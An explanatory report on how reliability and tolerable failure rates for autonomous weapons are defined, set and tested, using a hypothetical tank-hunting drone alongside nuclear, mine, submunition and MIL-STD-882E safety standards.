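# Reliability requirements for autonomous weapons, and whether any military system can be shown to be fully reliable

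## What reliability means for a weapon that selects its own targets

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It includes weapons whose operator can call off an attack, as long as the weapon will go ahead if the operator does nothing. Such weapons are already in service. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists several types: close-in weapon systems, which are rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship; active protection systems, which do much the same for armoured vehicles; and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect a target.

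The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, states that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Because no person checks each target before the weapon attacks, an error in its control software (which reads the sensors, classifies what they show and decides whether to attack) can lead to an attack on the wrong people. Whoever wants to field the weapon has to show that this happens rarely enough, and whoever approves it has to judge the evidence. They first need to agree on what to measure, which is hard because people use the word "reliable" for several different things.

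The definition of the weapon is also disputed at the edges. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a Pentagon in which no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive. The ICRC, for example, counts mines as autonomous weapons, while the directive excludes them. But the main dividing line is fairly clear. If a gunner picks out a tank or a particular formation of tanks and a missile homes in on it, the missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, is too broad to count as a human selection under the Department of Defense definitions, so a weapon sent to find any such tank in a valley is selecting its own targets.

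### One engagement, step by step

With a drone that hunts tanks, for example, a commander chooses an area and a time window, and an operator launches the drone. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, ICRC adviser Neil Davison explains that the person who activates such a weapon does not know specifically who or what it will strike, or precisely where or when.

The drone's sensors then measure the surroundings. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals as things a sensor might detect. A camera on the drone registers a patch of warm pixels with a certain outline, moving at a certain speed, rather than "a tank".

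The software then classifies the object by comparing the measurements with a target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British weapons policy organisation Article 36, defines a profile as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. A profile can be as crude as a minimum weight on a pressure plate. In a modern drone, it is more likely to involve a neural network, trained on many images, that scores from 0 to 1 how closely the object in the camera picture resembles an armoured vehicle.

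The software then compares the score with a fixed threshold. If the score is high enough and the other conditions hold (the object is inside the permitted area and the time window is still open), the drone attacks. Engineers call this comparison the decision to attack, though the ICRC rejects this usage and holds that the decision to attack always belongs to a human. The word "decision" is harmless as long as it means only this comparison.

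The last stage is the effect, in which the warhead may hit the object, miss it, fail to explode, or hit it and also kill people nearby.

Something can go wrong at any of these points, though most small defects have no serious effect. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes faults, errors and failures in computer hardware. A fault is a defect or disturbance in the equipment, an error is a wrong value that some faults produce, and a failure is a visible departure from correct behaviour, which only some errors cause. Dirt on the drone's lens, for example, is a fault. If the dirt raises a farm tractor's score from 0.2 to 0.6, the wrong score is an error. That error has no visible effect if the threshold is 0.9, but it causes a failure if the threshold is 0.5, because the drone then attacks the tractor.

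### Reliability, safety, effectiveness and security

Engineers use "reliability" in a narrow sense, to mean how dependably a system does what its specification requires under stated operating conditions. Those conditions are the places, weather, targets, bystanders and countermeasures that its makers designed and tested it for. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm. A weapon is effective if it hits valid targets, and secure if it resists interference such as jamming, false signals and hacking.

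Official usage combines these properties. Under the principle headed "Reliable", the Department of Defense promises to test the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of its AI systems within well-defined uses. Its definition of failure is just as broad, covering coding errors and malfunctions as well as decoys, enemy cyber-attacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. That breadth suits an official who must answer for all of it, but it is less useful to someone reading a test report, because in practice a system can have one of these properties without the others. A drone that flies home whenever its software detects an internal fault may be very safe but hardly ever complete a mission. Another may hit every tank on the test range and still accept a forged satellite-navigation signal that moves its permitted area over a town.

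The difference between reliability and safety is greatest when a weapon's specification is wrong, and mines are the clearest example. A pressure mine is designed to explode under a certain weight, and it may work as designed for decades, whether the weight is a soldier's or a farmer's. The ICRC describes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons whose use has had unacceptable humanitarian consequences. A lower rate of malfunction would not have prevented those consequences.

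More advanced software does not remove the problem. Suppose the drone's target profile amounts to "a large tracked vehicle with a hot engine, inside this area". A bulldozer or a tracked military ambulance would fit that description. If the drone attacks either one, its software has worked as specified and would pass a test against the specification. Engineers call this kind of test verification. They use validation to check that the specification itself fits the real use, and only validation can catch an error like this one.

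It therefore matters how an examiner defines a failure. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. An examiner who counts unintended engagements will include the bulldozer, while one who counts departures from the specification will not. Even a good definition leaves some room for judgement. Jenihhin and colleagues observe that engineers can predict objectively whether a hardware fault will reach a system's output, but that whether the result is a failure, and how serious a one, is partly subjective, which gives engineers room to argue for a milder classification.

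### Missing a target and attacking the wrong thing

A drone that hunts tanks can misclassify an object by passing over a tank or by attacking something else, such as a tractor. A miss mainly harms the side that launched the drone, which has wasted a flight and left an enemy vehicle in action, while a wrong attack harms whoever was in the tractor.

For a given classifier, changing the threshold reduces one kind of failure but increases the other. A tank under camouflage netting, half hidden by a barn, may score 0.6, and so may a combine harvester seen from an awkward angle. With a threshold below 0.6, the weapon would select both as targets, and with a higher one it would select neither. Better sensors or training data can reduce both kinds of failure by making the scores of tanks and harvesters differ more.

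Where to set the threshold for attacking depends on how much harm each kind of failure would do. The crew of a warship under missile attack may die if the close-in gun misses one missile, and there is usually little else in that piece of sky, so a low threshold is easy to defend there but not over farmland. A weapon with an impossibly high threshold would never attack the wrong thing, because it would never attack anything. The Department of Defense's definition of minimising failure excludes this approach. It requires reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

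### The example drone

A hypothetical armed drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles without human confirmation illustrates the trade-off. On each mission it has 100 encounters, which are occasions when it classifies an object and could attack it. Five of the objects are armoured vehicles, all valid enemy targets, and the other 95 are things such as cars, lorries and tractors. The drone recognises and attacks 95% of the armoured vehicles and wrongly attacks 1% of the other objects.

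On an average mission, the weapon therefore makes 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 correct attacks and 95 × 0.01 = 0.95 wrong ones, or 5.7 attacks in all. Since 0.95 / 5.7 = 1/6, one attack in six hits something that is not an armoured vehicle.

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this drone as "99% accurate". Of the 100 objects it meets, it classifies 98.8 correctly on average. The figure is so high because most of the objects are not tanks and the drone leaves nearly all of them alone. (A drone that never attacked anything would score 95% on the same measure.) What the buyer, and the people on the ground, need to know is how many of the attacks are wrong, and that depends on what the drone meets as well as on how well it classifies. The ratio of correct to wrong attacks is

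(0.95 ÷ 0.01) × (5 ÷ 95) = 95 × 1/19 = 5.

The 95 describes the drone and the 1/19 describes the place. Statisticians call the share of true targets among the objects met the base rate. With the same drone and the same software, a different base rate gives very different results:

| Armoured vehicles met | Other objects met | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong | Objects classified correctly |
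|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 96 | 97.0% |
| 5 | 95 | 4.75 | 0.95 | 1 in 6 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | about 1 in 2 | 99.0% |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 | all | 99.0% |

Accuracy rises slightly from the top row to the bottom, while a growing share of the attacks hit the wrong thing. If the drone is sent by mistake to a district with no armoured vehicles, it is still 99% accurate, even though everything it hits is a wrong target.

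This partly explains why a good record with existing autonomous weapons may not carry over to new ones. The ICRC finds that armed forces generally use existing ones only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. These uses fall near the top of the table. The ICRC also finds that armed forces are widening the range of targets and situations, for example with offensive loitering munitions. These newer uses fall further down the table.

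The same arithmetic applies to other threshold settings, here with invented figures for two of them. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts recognition to 80% and wrong attacks to 0.1% of other objects. The drone then makes 4 correct attacks and 0.095 wrong ones per mission, so about one attack in 43 is wrong. It also makes 0.75 fewer correct attacks per mission than at the original setting. Now suppose a looser threshold raises recognition to 99% and wrong attacks to 5%. The drone then makes 4.95 correct attacks and 4.75 wrong ones per mission, which is 0.2 more correct attacks and nearly four more wrong ones than at the original setting.

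### Per encounter, per mission, per hour

A failure rate is meaningless without its unit, because the same weapon can have very different rates per encounter and per mission. The example drone's rate of unintended engagement is 1% per encounter with an object that is not a target. The rate is 0.95% per encounter of any kind, a difference that is small here but would be large in a place full of tanks. On average, the drone makes nearly one unintended engagement (0.95) per mission.

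If missions average 0.95 wrong attacks and each encounter is independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack on a mission is 1 − 0.99⁹⁵, or about 62%. The figure is below 95% because some missions include two or three wrong attacks. Independence is a doubtful assumption, however. If one local make of tractor fools the classifier, the errors will cluster, so many missions will have no wrong attacks and a mission over a village where that tractor is common may have several. The average is the same whether the errors are independent or clustered, but an investigator would find very different problems.

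Rates per hour come from engineering fields where equipment can break down simply by running. Electronics engineers count "failures in time", the number of failures in a billion hours of operation, and Jenihhin and colleagues point out that this figure depends on which risks are understood to make up a "failure". Hours are the right unit for an engine or a memory chip but suit classification errors badly, because the drone can attack the wrong object only when it meets one. If a mission lasts two hours, the drone makes 0.475 wrong attacks per hour. Adding eight hours of flight over empty desert lowers the rate to 0.095, although the software and the number of wrecked tractors stay the same.

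### Three meanings of "fully reliable"

In September 2026, the US and Russian delegations to UN negotiations on autonomous weapons got requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably" removed from the draft text, according to *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's summary of a Washington Post report. Even if "reliably" had stayed in, governments could have read it in at least three ways, and the question of whether a weapon is "fully reliable" has the same ambiguity.

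Reliability could mean a failure rate of zero, which is the everyday sense and the strictest. Testers can never observe this directly for any weapon that sometimes attacks, because a run of trials without a failure gives only a confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results.

Reliability could mean a failure rate below that of human soldiers doing the same job. Showing this requires a figure for the soldiers, measured on the same mix of objects and in the same conditions. Suppose that human crews wrongly attacked 2% of the objects that were not targets. The example drone would make this mistake half as often, but it would still hit something it should not have on most missions. People may not accept this. Jenihhin and colleagues write that people expect more reliability from autonomous systems than from systems that humans operate, and tolerate less unsafe behaviour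 from them.

Reliability could also mean a failure rate below a stated limit, which is the reading closest to the Department of Defense's "acceptable levels". Whether a weapon counts as reliable then depends on the limit and its unit. The example drone easily meets a limit of one unintended engagement per 50 encounters with other objects, but it exceeds a limit of one per 100 missions by a factor of 95.

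## Setting the required failure rate

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires unintended engagements to stay within "acceptable levels" but gives no figure. Whoever writes the requirement for a new weapon must therefore name the harm, decide how often it may happen, and convert the answer into a rate that engineers can design for and testers can check. They should do this early in the programme. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes the US procedure, in which the organisation that wants an autonomous weapon first judges whether the risk is unacceptable given the benefit, and reviewers should finish their initial safety assurance before full engineering development begins. If the required failure rate is set after that stage begins, the designers may already have chosen the sensors and classifier that determine the actual rate.

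### From tolerated harm to a rate per encounter

For the example drone, the harm is an unintended engagement. That includes an attack on an empty lorry, which a requirement written in terms of civilian deaths would leave out. (A full specification would also reserve part of the allowance for unacceptable collateral damage around genuine tanks, but the example gives the whole allowance to attacks on the wrong object.)

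Suppose the commanders who will use the drone accept at most one mission in 100 with an unintended engagement. On each mission the drone meets 95 objects that are not armoured vehicles. If it wrongly attacks each of them with probability p, and the encounters are independent, the requirement is

1 − (1 − p)⁹⁵ ≤ 0.01.

When p is very small, the left-hand side is almost exactly 95p, so p can be at most 0.01 ÷ 95, or about 1 in 9,500. The rest of the example uses the rounded figure of 1 wrong attack in 10,000 encounters with other objects.

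The drone currently makes 1 wrong attack in 100 such encounters, so that rate has to fall by a factor of 100. Raising the threshold will not achieve this on its own. The stricter setting described earlier still produced 1 wrong attack in 1,000, ten times too many, and it already missed one tank in five.

Even a drone that met the requirement would do a good deal of damage over time. In 1,000 missions it would have 95,000 encounters with other objects and make about 9.5 wrong attacks. An official who agreed to "one mission in 100" may not have pictured nine or ten burnt-out cars and tractors. If the official starts from the whole campaign instead, the required rate can be far stricter:

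| Tolerated harm | Highest rate per encounter with another object |
|---|---|
| One mission in 100 with a wrong attack | about 1 in 9,500 |
| One wrong attack, on average, in 1,000 missions | 1 in 95,000 |
| A 5% chance of any wrong attack in 1,000 missions | about 1 in 1.9 million |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 200, and all three could pass for a cautious policy.

The conversion also depends on where the drone flies. Over a busier district with 950 other objects per mission, the same tolerance of one mission in 100 would require a rate of about 1 in 95,000 encounters. A requirement that sets a rate per encounter therefore needs to state the operating conditions. Because errors may cluster in a few missions, a careful requirement would limit both the share of missions with a wrong attack and the average number of wrong attacks.

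### Natural disasters as a yardstick

This arithmetic doesn't give commanders a reason to accept one bad mission in 100 rather than one in 1,000. In 1955 the US Army's Office of Special Weapons Development tried to set a principled limit on the risk of accidental nuclear explosions. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* reconstructs the Office's reasoning from a later military report.

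The Army's analysts assigned an equivalent explosive yield to each major American disaster of the previous fifty years, based on the deaths and damage it had caused. They then plotted how often disasters of each size occurred. They inferred that since the nation had survived these disasters, it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. They proposed limits of 1 in 100,000 per year for explosions above 10 megatons and 1 in 125 per year for those between 1 and 10 kilotons.

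Hellman found that with each step down in yield, the limits loosen by about the same proportion as the destroyed area shrinks, which keeps the expected harm per year roughly constant. The area an explosion destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its yield, so a bomb with a tenth of the yield destroys a bit more than a fifth of the area.

The overall level is harder to explain. Natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would match that average only if one explosion killed 50 million people, about a third of the US population at the time. Hellman considers that figure absurdly high and suspects either a worst-case assumption or careless work. If a large accidental explosion would have killed 5 million, the Army's principle would have permitted a limit of 1 in 10,000.

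The 1957 report itself predicted that the public would see a flood as tragic but unavoidable, and would blame a nuclear accident on irresponsible soldiers and scientists. It also questioned whether a peacetime limit should apply in a full-scale war, when enemy action would cause far greater losses. It suggested that the wartime rate should be whatever did not significantly hamper operations. Hellman does not endorse the comparison with natural disasters.

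Both 1957 objections also apply to the example drone. Tolerating a certain number of road deaths or artillery errors does not mean accepting the same number of deaths from software. If commanders may relax the limit whenever the stakes are high, it will be loosest in the wars where they use the drone most.

### What the limits for other weapons count

By the late 1960s, US agencies were assessing nuclear safety with probabilities that they could not compare. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, some calculated the chance of a detonation assuming an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, or a year or a lifetime. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, resolved the confusion by setting both the numbers and their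 units.

The criteria in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* are essentially Walske's. In normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash or a fire, it must not exceed 1 in a million per accident. If the conventional explosive inside the weapon detonates at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed 1 in a million.

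These limits are so strict because one failure could destroy a city and because the risk adds up across weapons and accidents. With a stockpile of 5,000 weapons, a risk of 1 in a billion per weapon becomes 1 in 200,000 overall. Weaver counts more than 30 accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960, and 30 accidents at a risk of 1 in a million each would carry a combined risk of about 1 in 33,000.

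The accident criterion assumes that an accident has happened, so a designer gets no credit for careful pilots. The same approach is useful for specifying an autonomous weapon. If the limit on failures is set per encounter with a non-target, a drone's maker cannot meet it by pointing out that most missions cross empty countryside.

Other weapons have much looser limits, and they count different things:

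| Weapon | Failure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon, normal conditions | Nuclear detonation before the enabling and arming signals | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| Nuclear weapon, accident | Nuclear detonation before the enabling signals | 1 in a million per accident |
| Munition fuze | Arming or firing before the arming sequence starts | 1 in a million |
| Remotely delivered anti-personnel mine | No self-destruction within 30 days | 10% of mines |
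| Remotely delivered anti-personnel mine | Still working as a mine after 120 days | 1 in 1,000 mines |
| Submunition (US policy of 2008) | Unexploded after use | 1% of submunitions |

The fuze limit comes from the US military standard MIL-STD-1316. A fuze sets off a munition's explosive, and arming makes the fuze able to do so. The limit mainly protects the soldiers who store, carry and load the munition. Armies handle so many shells that even if each had only a small chance of exploding in a depot or a gun barrel, accidents would soon kill some of their own people.

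The mine limits in Amended Protocol II (1996) to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons protect people who enter the area later. They apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90% of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. A back-up feature, such as a battery that runs down, must deactivate nearly all the rest, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain intact after a month and up to 10 may still be live after four months. These requirements limit only how long the mines stay dangerous, so a mine that kills a civilian on its second day does not violate them.

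Cluster munitions scatter small bombs called submunitions, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 US forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, or 100 in every 10,000. By then, submunitions had failed more often in combat than their makers had said they would. In 2017, with the deadline approaching and too few replacements available, the Pentagon dropped the 1% limit and let commanders keep using the older stock.

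The mine and submunition figures seem to reflect what manufacturers could build at a bearable cost more than any calculation of tolerable casualties. The nuclear criteria were based on the potential harm, but compliance took decades. According to Weaver, as late as 1990 only half of the US stockpile had the safety design that engineers developed to meet the criteria. *Nuclear weapon safety*, an account of an expert panel's findings, likewise concluded that the government would need to modify or retire most of the weapons then in the stockpile.

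Copying any of these numbers into the example drone's specification would be a mistake. The nuclear and fuze limits apply before anyone has given the weapon its signal to arm, when it should do nothing. The drone's dangerous period begins after activation, when it is supposed to use force in response to what it finds. Nuclear engineers can also choose the arming signal. They use switches that respond only to a particular pattern of pulses, one that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. A drone designer can't choose the signal for an attack, because that signal is the appearance of a tank, and a combine harvester may look similar.

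### The Pentagon's risk matrix

For weapons in general, US programmes use a method that ranks risks instead of fixing one limit. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, has engineers list each hazard, rate the severity of the worst result and estimate its probability. A matrix then gives the risk level:

| Probability, with example figures | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
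|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible, significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" includes permanent partial disability and injuries that put three or more people in hospital. The two lower categories cover lesser injuries and losses. Because a single death is enough for the top category, a mistaken attack that kills one tractor driver receives the same severity rating as one that kills a busload of people.

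The example figures are probabilities per unit of exposure, and each programme chooses the unit. It could be one missile firing, one flight hour or the whole life of an item. This choice can change the result. Take a drone that meets the requirement of 1 wrong attack in 10,000 encounters, and assume that a wrong attack kills someone:

| Unit of exposure | Probability of a wrong attack | Level | Risk |
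|---|---|---|---|
| One encounter with another object | 0.01% | Remote | Serious |
| One mission | 0.95% | Occasional | High |
| A service life of 100 missions | about 61% | Frequent | High |

Engineers may rate the risk of the same drone as "Serious" or "High" depending on the unit they use for probability. MIL-STD-882E requires a programme to document its numerical definitions of probability, so a reader can at least check which unit the engineers used.

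The risk rating determines how much authority someone needs to accept the risk, and even a high rating does not prohibit a weapon. For the two highest levels, a representative of the users must also formally agree. Warning labels and better training do not remove a hazard from the matrix, because engineers may call a hazard "eliminated" only if it can no longer occur. If they only make a catastrophic hazard improbable, it still rates as Medium.

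The Pentagon amended the standard in September 2023 to include harm to civilians. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes. The amended standard defines civilian harm to include deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, and adds civilian-harm requirements to those that a programme may need to identify and pass on to its suppliers. The action plan behind the amendment suggested features such as a pre-planned way to abort an attack after launch. None of the changes Hales lists sets a maximum rate of civilian harm.

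### Why software gets a different rating

The matrix requires a probability, but the Department of Defense does not consider probability and severity enough to assess software risk. Its standard says the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. A bearing manufacturer can run thousands of identical bearings until they wear out and calculate a failure rate. Software fails when a particular input meets a flaw in the design, not through wear. Each weapon's software is also largely unique, so past failures of other programs are weak evidence of how often it will fail.

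Engineers therefore rate software by how much control it has and how severe the consequences of a failure could be. The highest of the five control categories, "autonomous", applies when the software controls potentially dangerous hardware and nothing outside the software can detect a fault and prevent the harm. The second, "semi-autonomous", applies when independent safety mechanisms or an operator have time to intervene. In the third, a person or another system must complete the software's command, and redundant safeguards cover each known hazard. The fourth covers software that only informs an operator's decisions, and the fifth covers software that has no effect on safety.

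The example drone's control software is in the highest control category and its potential failures are catastrophic, so it needs the most demanding set of checks. Engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and then run in-depth safety tests. Giving an operator time to call off an attack would move the software down one category, but the required checks would stay the same. They become lighter only in the third category, where engineers may skip the code analysis. If a programme leaves part of the most demanding set undone, it must record a High contribution to risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of that risk.

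This approach directs effort to the most dangerous software without relying on an invented probability. But completing the checks does not establish a failure rate. Two drones could pass the same reviews even if one wrongly attacks ten times as many tractors as the other. The problem is worse with neural networks, because much of a network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and an engineer who reads the code will not find a line that confuses tractors with tanks. The 2012 standard has no specific guidance on machine learning. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, though the department had not yet decided whether to revise it.

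Army engineers set numerical reliability goals for software. The U.S. Army Combat Capabilities Development Command's *Reliable Software Statement of Work Language Guidance* (2022) advises officials to give software its own share of a weapon's reliability target so that programmers have a specific goal to test against. The guidance responds to programmes that discovered far too late that software was causing them to miss their specifications. Its list of software failures includes irreversible actions or decisions that contribute to a hazardous event, a category that would include a mistaken attack.

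The Army's approach and the safety standard are easier to reconcile than they look. A vehicle computer that crashes every 50 hours fails often enough for testers to estimate a rate within weeks, but they will see almost no failures of a kind that should occur once in a million uses. The example drone's requirement, 1 in 10,000 encounters, lies between these cases. For the drone, it makes sense both to set a number and to check the rigour of the development, because careful reviews may find a flaw that the trials missed, and trials may expose a confusion that no reviewer thought of.

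### How often programmes meet their requirements

Many weapons fail to meet much easier requirements than this. *State of Reliability* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2010), a memorandum from the head of the Pentagon's operational test office, reports that only 66% of the programmes on the office's oversight list that had completed initial operational tests met their reliability requirements. Only 44% of the programmes the office reviewed had a reliability plan. The figures are sixteen years old and cover conventional systems, so they are only a rough guide to how an autonomous weapon might fare today.

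Some programmes missed by a wide margin. The memorandum lists results for equipment that the Army tested in 2009, in average hours between failures serious enough to abort the system's operation:

| System | Required | Shown in the test | Supplier's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network kit | 112 | 33 | 1,615 |
| Small unmanned aircraft | 23 | 1.5 | not given |
| Small unmanned ground vehicle | 42 | 5.2 | not given |
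| Urban ground sensor | 105 | 25 | 4,187 |
| Tactical ground sensor | 127 | 52 | 1,258 |

The predictions deserve as much attention as the shortfalls. The supplier's prediction for the urban sensor was about 167 times higher than the test result. An official who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the sensor had a comfortable margin.

A programme can also appear to meet a requirement because of how it counts failures. The contractor for the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, stopped counting past failures once it believed it had fixed their causes. The test office compared this to judging a driver's chance of speeding by counting only the unpaid tickets. Production missiles were less than 60% reliable, and the department halted purchases until the contractor corrected the faults and the method. A requirement for the example drone should therefore state in advance which events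 count, and whether a wrong attack stays in the record after a software update.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense blamed the poor results partly on incentives. Reliable equipment is heavier and costs more, so a company that builds it may lose the contract to a cheaper bidder unless the buyer insists on reliability. A drone maker asked to reduce wrong attacks by a factor of 100 would face the same pressure while its competitors advertise range and speed.

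### An absolute limit or a human benchmark

The buyer could instead require the drone to make fewer wrong attacks than the crews who would otherwise do the job. Whether beating humans would be enough to justify the weapon is a separate moral question. With this benchmark, nobody has to decide how many wrong attacks are tolerable in the abstract, but the resulting limit may be very different. If crews wrongly attack 2% of the objects that are not targets, as in the earlier example, a drone could match them while making 200 times as many errors as the absolute limit of 1 in 10,000 allows. If crews make only one such error in 100,000 encounters, a drone could meet the absolute limit and still make ten times as many errors as the people it replaced. A cautious buyer could enforce whichever limit was stricter.

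A benchmark per encounter also doesn't account for how often commanders use the weapon. Suppose the drone makes half as many wrong attacks per encounter as a crew but is so cheap that commanders fly ten times as many missions. The total number of wrong attacks then rises fivefold, even though the drone meets the benchmark. A limit on total wrong attacks in a campaign would account for the extra missions.

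Armed forces may not have the data this benchmark requires, which is a count of all wrong attacks by crews, including unreported ones. According to Hales, the Pentagon's 2022 civilian harm plan aimed to standardise reports of civilian harm, set common procedures for investigating it and reduce the misidentification of targets. Standardised reports and investigations would help with the count, but if they missed half of the wrong attacks, the crews' error rate would appear to be half its true value, and the drone would face an unfairly strict test.

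Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many non-targets crews saw and left alone. Crews have good reason to report strikes but little reason to report every tractor they fly past. Without a count of those non-targets, an analyst can still work out what share of the crews' attacks were mistaken, but that share depends heavily on how many tanks were around, as the drone's figures showed.

Testers could avoid this problem by showing crews and the drone's software the same camera recordings. They would then know exactly how many tanks and tractors each had classified. The recordings should match the drone's operating conditions, and the buyer would have to say which crews set the standard, since novices and veterans may differ widely. The trial would still leave out much of what happens in combat, where crews can circle back, wait for a better view or radio someone who knows the area, but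 also get tired and frightened.

The comparison must also include missed targets, because crews and software can both avoid wrong attacks by holding fire more often. Suppose the crews who wrongly attack 2% of other objects also recognise 99% of the tanks. At its original setting, the example drone wrongly attacks 1% of other objects but finds only 95% of the tanks. With the looser threshold described earlier, it would match the crews' 99% but wrongly attack 5% of other objects. Whether the drone makes fewer wrong attacks than the crews therefore depends on its threshold, so a human benchmark has to state the share of real targets that both must find.

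## How many trials it takes to show a low failure rate

Once the buyer has set a failure rate, testers have to show that the drone meets it. The direct way is to fly missions, count the wrong attacks and work out which failure rates are compatible with the count. This takes days or weeks when failures are common, but can take centuries when they are very rare.

### A test without failures

Call the true failure rate per trial p. If the trials are independent and p stays the same throughout, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is

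(1 − p)ⁿ.

A drone that makes a wrong attack on exactly 1 mission in 100 has a 37% chance of flying 100 clean missions in a row, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that it does any better. Testers usually ask for a run so long that a drone at the limit would complete it only 5% of the time. They set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p.

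| Limit to show, at 95% confidence | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The 95% means that a drone with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test no more than one time in 20. It does not mean that a drone that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on the probability, before testing, that its failure rate was below the limit.

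A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half, and even a drone that meets the requirement can fail. A drone that makes wrong attacks on 1 mission in 200, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 missions without one. Even a drone with a tenth of the permitted rate would fail this test about a quarter of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a manufacturer therefore needs either a drone far better than the limit or a longer test that allows one or two failures.

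Testers have to choose between those tests before they start. If they plan for 299 missions and extend to 473 only after a failure, a drone with a failure rate exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Each further extension raises that probability again.

For the example drone, commanders accepted a wrong attack on one mission in 100. Showing that the drone meets this limit takes 299 missions in a row without a wrong attack, or about a month on a test range that runs ten a day. The current drone, which makes a wrong attack on 62% of its missions, would almost certainly fail on the first day. Showing a rate of no more than one in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean missions, or more than eight years at the same pace. Testing for the strictest of the earlier policies, which allowed a 5% chance of any wrong attack in a campaign of 1,000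 missions, takes about 58,400 clean missions, 58 times as many as the campaign.

### Why 95 encounters are not 95 trials

Counting encounters instead of missions would seem to shorten the testing. The engineers' version of the requirement allows 1 wrong attack in 10,000 encounters with other objects, and each mission supplies 95 such encounters, so testers could collect the 29,956 clean encounters they need in only 316 missions.

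The shortcut works only if the encounters are independent, but errors on the same mission tend to cluster because the drone flies over one area in one kind of light. Forty encounters with the same make of tractor are better evidence than one, but much weaker evidence than 40 independent trials.

After 316 clean missions, testers can say with 95% confidence that at most 1 mission in 106 includes a wrong attack. With 95 encounters per mission, that is about 1 wrong attack in 10,000 encounters if wrong attacks always come singly, as the shortcut assumed. At the other extreme, fog or a badly calibrated camera might cause the drone to wrongly attack everything it meets on a bad mission, and the rate would then be 1 in 106 encounters. The test results are compatible with both rates, so the shortcut's limit could be about 95 times too low.

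Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If each mission has m encounters and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of ρ, the mission counts as about m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. With 95 encounters and a modest correlation of 0.1, a mission counts as about nine trials, and the test needs about 3,280 missions instead of 316. Testers would have to estimate ρ from the way failures cluster, which they can't do if the test produces no failures.

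Counting whole missions avoids this problem, but missions may also depend on each other. If 1 in 50 types of vehicle fools the classifier and the range owns 20 types, chosen at random, there is a two-in-three chance that none of them fools it. Flying another thousand missions past the same 20 vehicles would then not reveal the flaw. For finding such flaws, the number of trials is closer to 20, and money would be better spent on more types of vehicle than on more missions.

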